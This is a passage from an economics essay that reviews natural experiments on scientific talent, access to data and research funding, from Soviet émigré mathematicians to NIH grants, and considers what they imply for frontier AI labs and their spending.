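Soviet officials opened their mathematicians' foreign mail and restricted where they could travel and publish. After decades of this, Soviet and American mathematicians specialised in different subjects. In the late 1980s the Soviets published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics. When the Soviet Union collapsed, 1,051 of its mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran (2012) used the difference in specialities to study how the newcomers affected Americans who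 did similar work.

After 1992, those Americans published less relative to their peers. A mathematician whose mix of fields matched the Soviet one exactly would have published about 0.13 fewer papers a year than one whose mix was unrelated to it. That comes to 2.2 fewer papers over 17 years, a period in which the average American mathematician published 6.8. Few people's work overlapped so completely, so the typical loss was much smaller.

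The émigrés brought new knowledge. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, told the *New York Times* in 1990 that he had asked a Soviet visitor for help with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years, and that he now expected to solve it. The share of American citations that went to Soviet research roughly tripled. Among the Americans whose work most resembled the Soviets', those who never coauthored a paper with an émigré produced about 19 percent fewer highly cited papers after 1992. Those who did coauthor with one showed no clear change, although the émigrés may have chosen stronger partners.

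But American universities created very few posts for the newcomers. The number of full-time staff with doctorates in PhD-granting mathematics departments rose only from 6,008 to 6,147 in the four years to 1994–95. Harvard's president and the head of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle, and all refused. Some American mathematicians moved to lower-ranked universities or left research.

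Borjas and Doran used Americans' earlier careers to predict how many papers they would have published each year from 1992 to 1999:

| Group | Predicted papers a year | Actual papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Americans with the most Soviet-like work | 5,062 | 4,015 |
| Americans in between | 3,519 | 3,607 |
| Americans with the least Soviet-like work | 901 | 1,253 |
| Soviet émigrés in the United States | – | 371 |
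| Total | 9,482 | 9,246 |

The total number of papers is about 2 percent below the prediction, or about 4 percent above it in a comparison that runs to 2008. Both differences are within the margin of error. So the arrival of 336 mathematicians, who were on average far more productive than their American colleagues, made no measurable difference to the total.

This may understate what they added, because journals have limited space and a better paper may replace a weaker one without changing the count. Borjas and Doran found slightly more citations than predicted, but this difference was not significant either.

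Chemistry had more room to expand, which probably explains much of the contrast between the chemists and the mathematicians. Companies could hire more chemists, and the patent office did not limit how many inventions it would accept. A mathematician who needed a university post usually had to compete with others for it.

Frontier AI labs have added research jobs very quickly, so newcomers are less likely to push other researchers out of the field altogether, but they may compete with them for compute. Based on the weight Ho and Whitfill give to staff, doubling a lab's researchers without adding compute would reduce the average researcher's contribution by 37 percent.

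### What a field loses when a star dies

If a few exceptional people drive a field, it should slow down when they die. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested this with 452 leading life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They identified 3,076 small research areas in which these scientists had worked and compared them with similar areas whose leading scientists were still alive.

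After a star scientist died, former collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the star's research area, while everyone else published 8.6 percent more. These counts exclude the star's own papers. Collaborators had written only about a tenth of the papers, so the total rose by roughly 5 percent, though this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The extra papers came mainly from scientists who had worked in other areas, and an unusually large share became highly cited.

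Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders are reluctant to challenge a field's leader. Star researchers did not seem to keep outsiders away by controlling grants or journals, although fewer outsiders entered fields where a star's close collaborators had such control. A famous researcher may therefore hold back some approaches while advancing others.

This is compatible with the lasting damage in Germany because Waldinger studied universities, while Azoulay and colleagues studied research areas. A university that loses a star may never hire anyone as good, but a research area can attract people from anywhere. But those people give up other work to enter the area, so its growth doesn't show that biomedical research as a whole gained.

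Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to fields where equipment is so expensive that a few large teams do all the work, such as particle physics. Frontier AI fits that description much better than most of biomedicine does, because few outsiders could test a new method at full scale, no matter who leads the field.

### What visa lotteries show

American employers can use the H-1B visa to hire foreign graduates for specialised jobs. Companies may hire up to 85,000 new H-1B workers a year, while universities and non-profit research organisations have no limit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Measuring the Impacts of the H-1B Visa Program on U.S. Labor Markets* (2025). In some years too many companies applied and the government drew lots, which is as close to a controlled trial as migration research usually gets.

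*The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms* (Doran, Gelber and Isen, 2022) compared winners and losers of the 2006 and 2007 visa lotteries. In companies with ten or fewer employees, one extra visa raised patenting over the next eight years by an estimated 0.03 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.47 percent. Each visa also displaced about 1.5 other workers, although the data are consistent with one-for-one replacement.

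The jobs these workers did make the result less surprising. Most applications were for "systems analysis and programming", at salaries closer to those of computer support staff than of software engineers. If companies could have found similar workers elsewhere, we would expect little effect on invention. We can therefore learn little from the study about visas for people who design and train frontier models. The lotteries alone provided too little data on large, inventive companies, but Doran and colleagues also found no increase in patents at these companies when they used other methods.

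In *The Impact of Immigration on Firms and Workers*, Mahajan, Morales and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion about the 2008 lottery. Each successful application added 0.29 foreign-born graduates to a company's staff, with no overall loss of jobs for people born in the United States. Winning companies were also 2.5 percentage points more likely to survive.

The Congressional Research Service notes that the two studies cover different years and companies and rely on different assumptions. Doran and colleagues assume that each successful application brought in one extra H-1B worker. Mahajan and colleagues had to infer which companies had lost the visa lottery, because the government had not kept those records.

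The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Doran and colleagues found that each visa in the 2008 lottery displaced only about 0.7 other workers. Each visa would therefore increase a company's total staff by about 0.3, very close to the 0.29 in the other study. The 2008 lottery covered applications from the first day, whereas most companies in the earlier lotteries had already secured other H-1B workers that year and may have needed the extra one less.

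Neither study followed the people who did not get visas. If they did the same work in another country, a visa would move research to the United States without adding much to the world's total. The gain would be larger if they could use their skills fully only in the United States.

US policy has since become more restrictive. In September 2025 a presidential proclamation imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B applications for workers outside the country. The payment is small beside a frontier lab's budget but could stop a startup from hiring these workers. Myers (2026), in *Identification and Development of AI Talent in the United States*, argues that restrictions shrink the pool of people available to American companies and universities, and that uncertainty may deter top researchers. This is plausible, but measuring any effect on AI will take time. Doran and colleagues needed eight years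 of patent data, and the Congressional Research Service notes that researchers often wait a long time for access to tax and employment records.

### Where AI researchers train and work

American AI research relies heavily on people from abroad. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers whose papers were accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019. More than two thirds of those who worked in the United States had taken their first degree elsewhere, according to findings quoted in *Global AI Talent Flows* (2021). Worldwide, 53 percent worked outside the country of their first degree. Of the whole group, 29 percent were educated in China, and more than half of these had gone on to study, work and live in the United States.

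MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) found that the United States was still the most popular place to work. People with undergraduate degrees from America or China made up 75 percent of top researchers at American institutions, up from 58 percent in 2019. Myers reports that international students earned nearly 60 percent of AI-related PhDs at American universities over the past decade.

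China now trains more of the world's AI researchers and keeps more of them. By 2025, about half of the researchers at NeurIPS had begun their careers there. The share of Chinese graduates in this group who stayed in China had more than doubled since 2019, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. Nine of the ten most common undergraduate universities among these researchers were Chinese. These figures cover people who publish at conferences, and staff at frontier labs may do so less often than academics.

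The change also affects how much migration adds to AI progress worldwide. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI, told KrASIA in *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* that five or ten years earlier researchers had to go to the United States to do the best work, but that by 2025 China offered many opportunities to do leading research. If he is right, a Chinese researcher who moved to America in 2015 probably gained more by moving than one who moves today. American restrictions would then hurt the United States more than they hurt AI progress worldwide.

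DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models came close to the best American ones in early 2025, shows how much a lab can achieve with researchers trained in its own country. More than half of the 223 researchers named on its five main papers had never left China to study or work, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI Talent Base*. The Hoover Institution reports that only 49 of the 201 researchers whose careers could be traced had ever held a research post in the United States, and most of those 49 did so for a year or less.

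American experience may still have helped. Johnston and Zegart's later update, *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, found that the 80 researchers with any American affiliation were the most accomplished group at DeepSeek, averaging 4,108 citations. The company's other staff could also learn from published American research without leaving China.

Johnston and Zegart also found that 70.3 percent of DeepSeek's internationally mobile researchers had ended up in China. We can't infer from this how many Chinese researchers return from abroad, because everyone in the sample had contributed to a Chinese company's papers. People who built their whole careers in America had little chance of being counted.

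### Whether a few people matter more than the total

DeepSeek's core team is fairly even in quality, while OpenAI has a few very highly cited people who stand out, according to The Decoder's *US think tank warns of "reverse brain drain" in China's AI sector*. Both companies have built strong models, so having a few famous researchers does not seem to be essential.

Citations are a poor guide to who matters at a lab, though. The median citation count for DeepSeek's researchers rose from 249 to 681 between the two Hoover studies, partly because other scientists were citing the company's recent papers. Citations also take years to build up. CSET's summary of *Voices of Innovation* listed 217 of the most influential AI researchers in the United States in 2022, and most were late in their careers or retired. A list like that can easily miss a young engineer who knows how to keep a large training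 run working.

Evidence from other sciences suggests that exceptional researchers matter more to their employers than to their fields. German universities never made up for the scientists they lost, but in biomedical research other scientists filled the gaps left by stars. This would help explain why AI labs compete so hard for individuals, even if the field would progress at a similar pace without any one of them.

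That competition became very expensive in 2025. In June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff $100 million signing bonuses. Altman was a rival describing offers rather than accepted deals, but even much smaller sums would be extraordinary for researchers.

A researcher can be worth such pay without having an extraordinary effect on progress. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on compute. A researcher who makes that compute 1 percent more productive is worth about $100 million a year to the lab. If software efficiency triples every year, a 1 percent improvement equals only about three days of progress. The same skill becomes more valuable as the lab's compute budget grows, so rising pay need not mean that talent has become scarcer or more important to the science.

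A lab may also offer more because hiring a rival's researcher sets back the rival's project, which helps the lab commercially but doesn't help AI research as a whole. The offers are good evidence that labs want more people with proven experience of frontier work than they can easily find. They are much weaker evidence that more ordinary graduates would speed up AI, because those graduates can't yet do the work labs are paying for.

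Moves between labs can still add to progress. Researchers who change employers bring some knowledge of which methods worked and which failed, and their former colleagues keep that knowledge too. When labs publish little, such moves may be one of the main ways ideas spread, and they could save the new employer from repeating expensive experiments. Confidentiality agreements limit what researchers can share, and a lab that keeps losing staff may tell each of them less.

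When a professor leaves a university for a frontier lab, students lose a teacher, and outsiders may also lose access to the professor's new results. With the German chemists, nearly all of the measured gain came from other people who entered their fields, so a secretive lab could miss some of the benefit of hiring a leading scientist. But it could recover much of that benefit by training its own recruits, which studies of papers and student startups would not detect.

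## Natural experiments on access to data, materials and published knowledge

Secrecy at one lab matters to AI progress only if outsiders would have done something useful with the knowledge. The best causal evidence on this comes from natural experiments in which a war, a lawsuit or a change in a government's prices suddenly opened or closed access to existing work. These experiments concern mice, genes, satellite images, books and patents, not modern AI. Most measure follow-on work, meaning later papers, patents or products that build on the original.

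### Mice and genes

In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two kinds of engineered mice. Onco mice are prone to cancer, and Cre-lox mice let scientists alter a gene in chosen tissues. DuPont limited how academics could use them and claimed rights over later discoveries. It then signed two agreements with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American medical research agency. One allowed free use of the Cre-lox patents for non-commercial biomedical research, and the other, the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1999), did much the same for Onco mice. A non-profit laboratory agreed to supply the animals.

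*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) tracked citations to more than 2,000 papers that each introduced a research mouse. About a tenth of the papers described mice that the agreements made more accessible, and the rest served as a comparison. An earlier version of the study estimated that the agreements increased citations by 20 to 40 percent. Most of the new citations came from researchers or institutions that had not cited that mouse before. The citing papers also appeared in a wider range of journals and had many keywords not previously linked to the mouse.

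The kind of research that grew depended on what had been restricted. Cre-lox mice had been hard to get, and easing access to them led to more basic research. Scientists could already get Onco mice but needed a separate licence as they moved towards applications, and research with these mice grew on the applied side.

Some of this increase may come from scientists switching from other mice to the freed ones, which would raise citations to the freed mice without adding to biology as a whole. The new keywords don't rule this out, because a scientist who switches mice can bring an existing topic along.

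Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, studied a restriction that everyone knew would be brief. The company Celera and the public Human Genome Project were both sequencing the human genome. Celera's 2001 draft included 1,682 genes, out of 27,882, that the public project had not yet sequenced. Academics could use Celera's data for non-commercial research, but commercial users needed a licence, and drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access. By 2003 the public project had sequenced all these genes itself, which made the data free for anyone to use.

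By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene and 2.1 on each of the other genes sequenced in 2001. About 3 percent of the Celera genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 percent of the others. Part of the gap arose because the public project had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes first. Williams therefore also compared the same genes before and after they became free, and the 1,047 Celera genes that became free in 2002 with the 635 that became free in 2003. Scientists had been about equally interested in these two groups beforehand.

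She concludes that Celera's restrictions reduced follow-on research and products by 20 to 30 percent. The genes freed in 2003 soon attracted as many new papers each year as those freed in 2002, but knowledge about them did not catch up. Her data are consistent with a permanent lag of one year for each extra year of restriction.

### Who comes in when access gets cheaper

Landsat is an American satellite programme that has photographed the Earth since 1972. From 1985 a private operator charged $4,400 an image and prohibited buyers from sharing images. The government took the programme back in 1995, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images for free. A typical study needed at least six images, so the minimum cost of its images fell from $26,400 to $15,000, or to nothing if a colleague already had them.

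*Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, 2020) matched about 24,000 Landsat papers to the places they studied. Clouds and technical faults had left some areas with few good images, so cheaper access should have helped research on those areas less. After 1995, the number of papers on well-photographed areas tripled relative to the others, and the number of highly cited papers rose sixfold. Both increases started from very small numbers, since the average area had only 0.15 papers a year. Still, the rise in highly cited papers suggests that cheaper data led to some strong research.

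Growth was strongest among scientists at lower-ranked universities and in poorer countries. Nagaraj and colleagues also compared papers by newcomers to Landsat data with papers with at least one author who had used the data before 1995.

| New to Landsat research after 1995 | Newcomers' papers | Earlier users' papers |
|---|---|---|
| Places studied | 3,982 | 1,965 |
| Journals | 1,275 | 486 |
| New words in abstracts, per paper | 2.49 | 1.73 |

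Newcomers wrote more papers, which explains part of the difference in places and journals, but each of their papers was also 15 percent more likely to cover a new place. They often studied places close to home. One Chinese study used Landsat to research a disease that freshwater snails spread in Sichuan. These counts describe what happened after 1995 and have no comparison group, so they are weaker evidence than the growth in papers.

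During the Second World War, the American government seized German-owned copyrights and, from 1942, gave American publishers six-month licences to reprint German science books. Biasi and Moser found that the books' average price fell by 25 percent. They tracked English-language citations to 283 chemistry and mathematics books from 1920 to 1970, according to NBER's *Confiscation of German Copyrights Boosted US Math and Science* (2018).

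For comparison, Biasi and Moser used Swiss books in the same subjects, as they explain in an article for the Cato Institute. Switzerland was neutral, so its copyrights stayed in force, and its scientists also wrote mainly in German. Biasi and Moser's preferred estimate, quoted by Boing Boing (2018), is that the programme raised citations by 67 percent.

*Effects of Copyrights on Science* (2018) reports that each 10 percent fall in book prices was associated with 43 percent more citations. That rate can't hold for every price cut, because a 25 percent fall would then have more than doubled citations. The evidence on who benefited is more useful. Cheaper books reached less wealthy libraries, and citations rose most in the places that received them. New doctorates and patents that drew on the books also increased. The published version (2021) attributes the increase to lower access costs, which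 let scientists at less affluent institutions use the books in their own research.

Research materials can be hard to obtain even when they are cheap. Biological resource centres store cell lines, microbes and other living materials, and send them to scientists on request. Work by Jeffrey Furman and Scott Stern shows that such collections significantly increase the impact of shared materials, according to *The challenges faced by living stock collections in the USA*. Stern told MIT News that the centres make later results more precise and cheaper, presumably because scientists using the same strain can compare their findings.

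Easier access brought in people who previously couldn't afford the material or get permission to use it, and they often asked different questions. Openness therefore lets more researchers work on a problem, as well as giving existing researchers more to build on. But studying a wider range of topics doesn't necessarily help solve a field's hardest problem.

### What private reward pays for

Restrictions can also speed up research if the prospect of profit attracts funding for work that would otherwise come later or not at all. The Human Genome Project originally aimed to finish in 2005. In May 1998, Celera announced that it would sequence the genome within three years. The public project then moved its deadline up to 2003, and many observers attributed the change to Celera.

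Williams did not estimate the value of this head start, but her figures allow a rough comparison. If Celera genes had attracted as much research as the others from 2001, scientists would have published about 1,400 more papers on them by 2009, or about 2.5 percent of the papers on all genes. Three months is 2.8 percent of nine years, so if Celera's entry brought the whole genome forward by even three months, the gain might have offset the loss. Williams suggests that a government could have secured both benefits by buying Celera's rights and releasing the genes immediately.

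Cheaper access to engineered mice does not seem to have discouraged the people who made them. In the 2016 version of *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray and colleagues found no fall in the creation of new ones. However, the agreements covered only non-commercial research, so DuPont could still charge companies. The result is good evidence for free academic access, but it doesn't show what would happen if an inventor lost all income from an invention.

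### When a court settlement frees a company's patents

The Bell System, which ran most of the American telephone network, came closer to that position. In 1956 it settled an antitrust lawsuit by agreeing to license its existing patents to almost anyone for free. The agreement covered 7,820 patents, 1.3 percent of all patents in force in the United States. Bell had previously charged royalties of 1 to 6 percent of a product's net sales.

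Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, compared 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 others of the same age and technology that had received as many citations. From 1955 to 1960, other companies cited the Bell patents 17 percent more than they otherwise would have. The increase was 32 percent among individual inventors and small, young companies, but only about 6 percent among everyone else. General Electric, Westinghouse and two other large companies, which already had access to Bell's patents through earlier agreements, didn't cite them more. This makes it unlikely that Bell's inventions had simply become more useful.

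Estimates from other studies vary widely. Watzinger and colleagues cite one that found 50 percent more follow-on work after courts struck patents down, others that found 10 to 20 percent more in biotechnology and chemistry, and one on gene patents that found no effect. The 50 percent estimate may be unusually high because people go to court over the patents that block them most. The harm a patent does seems to depend on how hard it is to license.

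Freeing Bell's patents had no measurable effect on follow-on work in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. Rivals could use Bell's technology but had almost nobody to sell to, because Bell's own companies still bought nearly all the country's telephone equipment and refused to connect telephones Bell had not made. In other industries, patenting in fields with freed patents rose by 25 percent over five years relative to similar fields, according to the same researchers' 2017 summary for VoxEU. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, credited the lawsuit with helping to start the commercial semiconductor industry.

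Bell kept investing in research. Its parent company's research spending stayed at about 0.5 percent of revenue, and the staff of Bell Labs grew from 10,000 in 1955 to 12,000 in 1960. Bell shifted its research towards telecommunications, the only business the settlement allowed it to enter. It built on its own patents slightly less, but the increase among other companies was larger than this decrease.

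Forced sharing can still discourage research, though Bell's circumstances limited this effect. Regulators set Bell's prices so that it earned a fair return on its investments, which gave it little reason to cut research. The free licences also covered only patents that Bell already had, and it could charge reasonable fees for new ones. The settlement therefore reduced the reward for past work much more than the reward for future work.

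### When a government keeps inventions secret

During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, about one in 25. The applications covered fields including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. Inventors could not appeal, and from 1941 anyone who disclosed a secret invention risked two years in prison. The government lifted nearly all the remaining orders in November 1945. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studied what happened to the inventions and the companies behind them.

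Companies that had received more secrecy orders in a field were less likely to patent in it after the war, until at least 1960. This was mainly true of small companies and those without government research contracts. They may have kept later inventions as trade secrets, but Gross thinks they did less research in these fields, because large companies would have been more likely to switch to trade secrets, and their patenting fell less.

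Most secrecy orders ended together, so earlier applications were generally kept secret longer, and Gross used this difference to measure the effect on follow-on work. The orders typically delayed patents on applications from 1940 or 1941 by about two and a half years but hardly delayed those from 1945. Among inventors without government contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940, after adjusting for differences between years and technologies. Secrecy had no such effect on contractors' patents, perhaps because contractors could get permission to share their inventions with military suppliers.

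Longer secrecy mainly reduced citations from patents filed three or four years later, and the gap then faded. Gross describes this as a missing generation of follow-on inventions. Other inventors eventually returned to the ideas, so most of the measured loss was delay.

The policy kept sensitive technology hidden. New technical words from the titles of secret patents did not become much more common in other patents and in books until 1945. DuPont's product catalogues for 1944 and 1946 contained almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents, but by 1949 those terms were about as common there as terms from other patents.

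Secrecy orders also denied inventors a patent, and often any sales, while they were in force. This lost reward partly explains why companies later patented less. A frontier lab that keeps a method secret is in a very different position because it can still profit from it.

### How far the results carry over to AI

Code and trained models can spread faster than anything in these studies because copying a file costs almost nothing, whereas someone has to breed and ship each mouse, and even the cheaper Landsat images cost $2,500 each. Releases are also harder to reverse. The American government could have stopped renewing its publishers' licences, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

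However, AI knowledge often leaks without being published. Researchers at frontier labs often move to competitors and take some of what they know with them, whereas wartime secrecy lasted for years because inventors faced prison for breaking it. If rival labs already know a method, publishing it should help them about as little as the free licences helped General Electric. Most of the benefit would go to universities, small companies and labs in other countries.

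Even a short delay can matter in AI because the field moves quickly. If Williams's result applied to AI, keeping a method secret for six months would delay follow-on work by about six months. When software efficiency triples every year, that delay means a 1.7-fold difference in efficiency, although only for the part of the work that depends on the secret method. Outsiders may also reach the same result another way, which is harder when the secret is a human gene.

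The need for compute is probably the biggest obstacle to applying these results to frontier AI. A chemist could use a reprinted German book with the equipment already in the laboratory, but someone who learns how a frontier lab trains its models can't repeat the training without a huge number of chips. Bell's rivals in telecommunications had a similar problem, because they had the technology but lacked the customers to make use of it.

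Suppose that publishing a method attracts 30 percent more researchers to a line of work but no extra compute. Research effort would rise by only 9 percent with the weight of 0.33 that Ho and Whitfill give to staff at a frontier lab, and by 20 percent with a weight of 0.7, which may be more accurate for research that needs little computing. Openness should therefore do more for research on small models, new applications and theory than for the largest training runs. The gain at the frontier would be greater if outsiders used little compute to discover something that the labs could then use at full scale.

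The evidence on incentives is harder to apply to frontier labs. Bell had a regulated income, DuPont kept its commercial rights, and the American government had little reason to protect the future earnings of German publishers in wartime. Frontier labs depend on investors who expect the next model to earn back its cost. Forcing these labs to give away each new model could reduce research spending much more than the 1956 settlement did, especially if competitors could offer the same model without paying to develop it. Releasing older models would put less income at risk, but outsiders would also gain less.

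## Natural experiments on research funding, and what AI money buys

How much research a lab would lose if its investors left depends on what their money was buying and whether anyone else would have paid for it. Economists have studied the same problem with public grants. Officials usually rank applications and fund those above a cutoff. Applications just above the cutoff are hardly better than those just below it, so comparing the two groups comes close to an experiment.

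### Grants to scientists and to fields

At the NIH, about 180 review committees each score applications in their own area of science. The agency's 27 institutes and centres, most of which cover a disease or a part of the body, then fund their assigned applications in order of rank until the money runs out.

In *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) studied every application for a standard NIH research grant from 1980 to 2000. Winning a grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one more paper over the next five years, an increase of 7 percent. They think this is probably because scientists who are denied an NIH grant find money elsewhere. If so, the result shows how much better an NIH grant is than the applicant's next option, which may be another grant of similar size, rather than how much better it is than no funding at all.

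The result also depends on whose papers are counted. Sattari, Bae and colleagues (2022), in *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output*, used payment records from 72 American university campuses to find everyone who worked on a lab's grants, including students and technicians. An extra $100,000 came with about 0.8 more papers by these people over the next three years, or one paper for every $125,000. Most of the gain came from papers that did not list the head of the lab as an author. This is weaker evidence than comparing applicants just above and just below a funding cutoff, because the NIH may favour labs that are about to do well. Some of the junior staff might also have written similar papers in another lab.

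*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) examines how funding affects a whole field. It divides NIH research into areas that each combine a disease with a scientific approach, such as cancer and cell signalling. In some years, unusually many of an area's applications fall just above an institute's funding line, so the area gets a windfall. If ten of its applications are close to the line and seven win instead of the expected five, the windfall is two grants.

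An extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led companies to obtain 2.7 more patents. The count includes all company patents on related subjects, whether or not they cite NIH research, so it accounts for companies that cut back their own research because the government was already doing the work. Half of the extra patents were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for, so studies that look only at the intended disease would miss them.

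### Companies that could not borrow

The US Department of Energy gives small companies grants of $150,000 to show that an idea works, then grants of up to $1 million for larger demonstrations. Officials rank the applicants in each competition before they know how many will win. In *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, Howell (2014) used these rankings to compare companies on either side of the cutoff for winning a grant.

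The first grant raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from 10 to 19 percent, or one additional venture-backed company for every $1.7 million in grants. It also tripled the number of patents a company obtained within three years and raised its chance of earning revenue from 52 to 63 percent. The effect was largest for the youngest companies and when venture capital was scarce.

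Howell thinks the grant money helped because it paid for a working prototype that the company could show to investors. For example, Oscilla Power, a Seattle company that generates electricity from ocean waves, won a grant in May 2011, spent it on engineering and tests, and raised $1.6 million from venture investors that November. Howell also found that the officials' rankings did not predict which companies would succeed, which makes it less likely that the grants helped by signaling quality to investors.

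The $1 million grants had little or no measurable effect. By then many of the best companies had found investors and no longer applied. A rule excluding companies mostly owned by investors probably kept others out, according to Howell's later summary of her work, NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*. She also found that when larger companies won many grants, the grants seemed to replace private money. Similarly, tax credits for people who invest in startups raised the number of such investments by about 18 percent but did not lead to more high-tech companies or jobs, partly because much of the money went into deals that would have happened anyway.

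Howell's results don't show that total investment in energy startups rose, since investors may have moved money from companies outside the programme. But within the programme, the winners' success did not seem to hurt the losers.

### A country's whole research budget

A grant study can't capture benefits that reach the entire economy. To look for these, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, classified every major change since the Second World War in the research budgets of five US federal agencies, including the NIH and NASA. They wanted to find changes that were mostly unexpected and had little to do with the state of technology or the economy. They then tracked productivity, meaning how much businesses produce from given amounts of labour and equipment, for up to 15 years after each change.

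Productivity rose after increases in nondefence research, but the effect became clear only after 8 to 15 years. If government research capital (the accumulated value of past research spending, less depreciation) rises by 1 percent, productivity eventually rises by about 0.2 percent. Some of that increase comes from schools, universities and roads that state and local governments built in the same years. Without their contribution, the increase is 0.11 percent for government research as a whole and about 0.06 percent for the nondefence part.

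Nondefence research capital has averaged only 3.9 percent of national income. Dividing the elasticity of 0.06 by 0.039 gives about 1.5, so each extra dollar of this capital adds about $1.50 to output every year. Fieldhouse and Mertens put the return at 140 to 210 percent and attribute at least a fifth of postwar productivity growth to this research. Their estimates depend heavily on whether they correctly judged why Congress changed each budget. Few economists would be confident in an exact figure from a single country's history, but even half the return would be very high.

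Their results for defence research were inconclusive. They suggest that secrecy may limit what other people can learn from it, and that more of the money goes to developing products than to basic science. The benefits may also take more than 15 years to appear.

### Who can replace lost money

These findings are more consistent than they seem, because some recipients can replace lost funding more easily than others. An established scientist who loses one grant can apply for another, so the measured effect is close to zero. A young company with an untested idea often has no other source of funding, so a grant can make more difference. When a whole field or country loses funding, its researchers can't replace the total by competing for what remains. Estimates at that level therefore include research that would not have happened without the money, as well as benefits to people who received none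 of it.

Research can also change when company money replaces government funding. Howell and four colleagues studied researchers at 22 universities whose federal funding fell. The researchers published less, especially basic and highly cited work. Their chance of founding a high-tech startup nearly halved, while their chance of being an inventor on a patent doubled. This is partly because companies replaced some of the government's money and claimed rights over the results.

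A government grant would be least likely to produce additional research if it went to a frontier AI lab, because the lab could raise the money elsewhere. A government that wants more research would do better to fund a university group or a new company without investors, though the next large advance in capability may not happen there.

### When the money raises pay

More funding can also raise the price of research without producing more of it. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) noted that most research spending goes on salaries and that the number of scientists changes little when pay rises. He found that American government research spending raised scientists' wages significantly, especially in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering.

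Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30 to 50 percent too high. A programme that seemed to add 100 units of research would then really have added 67 to 77. Companies that received no government money also had to pay more for scientists, so they probably did less research. (GATE's assumption that 1 percent more money yields only 0.35 percent more research labour allows for the same problem.)

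The shortage should ease as higher pay attracts students, but not soon enough for a lab that wants to expand this year. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that increases in nondefence research budgets led to more science and engineering doctorates and more working researchers.

Funding also can't easily draw scientists from other subjects. Kyle Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, studied NIH competitions that each set aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. From the competitions scientists chose to enter, he inferred that a scientist would want about $4 million in return for changing their research by 30 percent, which is more than any common NIH grant provides. Winners published more on the chosen topic, but the effect faded after four to five years.

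Similarity to a scientist's past work mattered far more than budget size. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1 percent for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. The published study, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), adds that targeted grants may still be worth their cost because they attract more productive scientists.

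The NIH figures come mostly from biomedical researchers who chose their own projects. A company can tell its staff what to work on and can hire people who already have the right skills, so moving researchers between AI projects should be much cheaper. The figures are more relevant to a government that hopes to turn established biologists into AI researchers.

### What a frontier lab spends its money on

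Sattari and colleagues found that employees account for 68 percent of direct costs at labs with NIH funding. These labs also spend about three quarters of any extra money on employees, whereas frontier AI labs spend their money very differently.

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $13 billion, as Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. The figures come from audited accounts that Zitron (2026) first described in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. About $19 billion went to research and development and nearly $6 billion to sales, marketing and other costs, according to the Chinese news service Cailian Press (财联社, 2026) in *OpenAI's Spending Last Year Reached $34 Billion*.

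The accounts can be combined with estimates from Epoch AI. It projected that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on research compute in 2025, up from $5 billion in 2024. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that only 9.6 percent of the 2024 sum paid for the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. The rest paid for experiments, the production of artificial training data, and models that never came out. If that share was the same in 2025, the $34 billion divides roughly like this:

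| OpenAI's spending in 2025 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Compute for experiments and other research | $8 billion |
| Compute for final training runs | $1 billion |
| Other research costs, including salaries, stock awards and data | $10 billion |
| Sales, marketing and other costs | $6 billion |
| Remainder, probably mostly compute to run models for customers | $9 billion |

The last row fits a separate estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) implies that OpenAI spent around $17 billion on compute in 2025 and used about half of it to serve customers. Cailian Press does not split the $10 billion between pay and data, two of the inputs that people most want to compare.

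By this estimate, compute took about 47 percent of OpenAI's research spending, less than the two thirds that Ho and Whitfill guessed for frontier labs. If the rest went to staff, doubling the staff alone would raise research effort by 44 percent, instead of the 26 percent implied by their guess. The 44 percent is an upper limit, because some of the money bought data and some of the staff worked on products.

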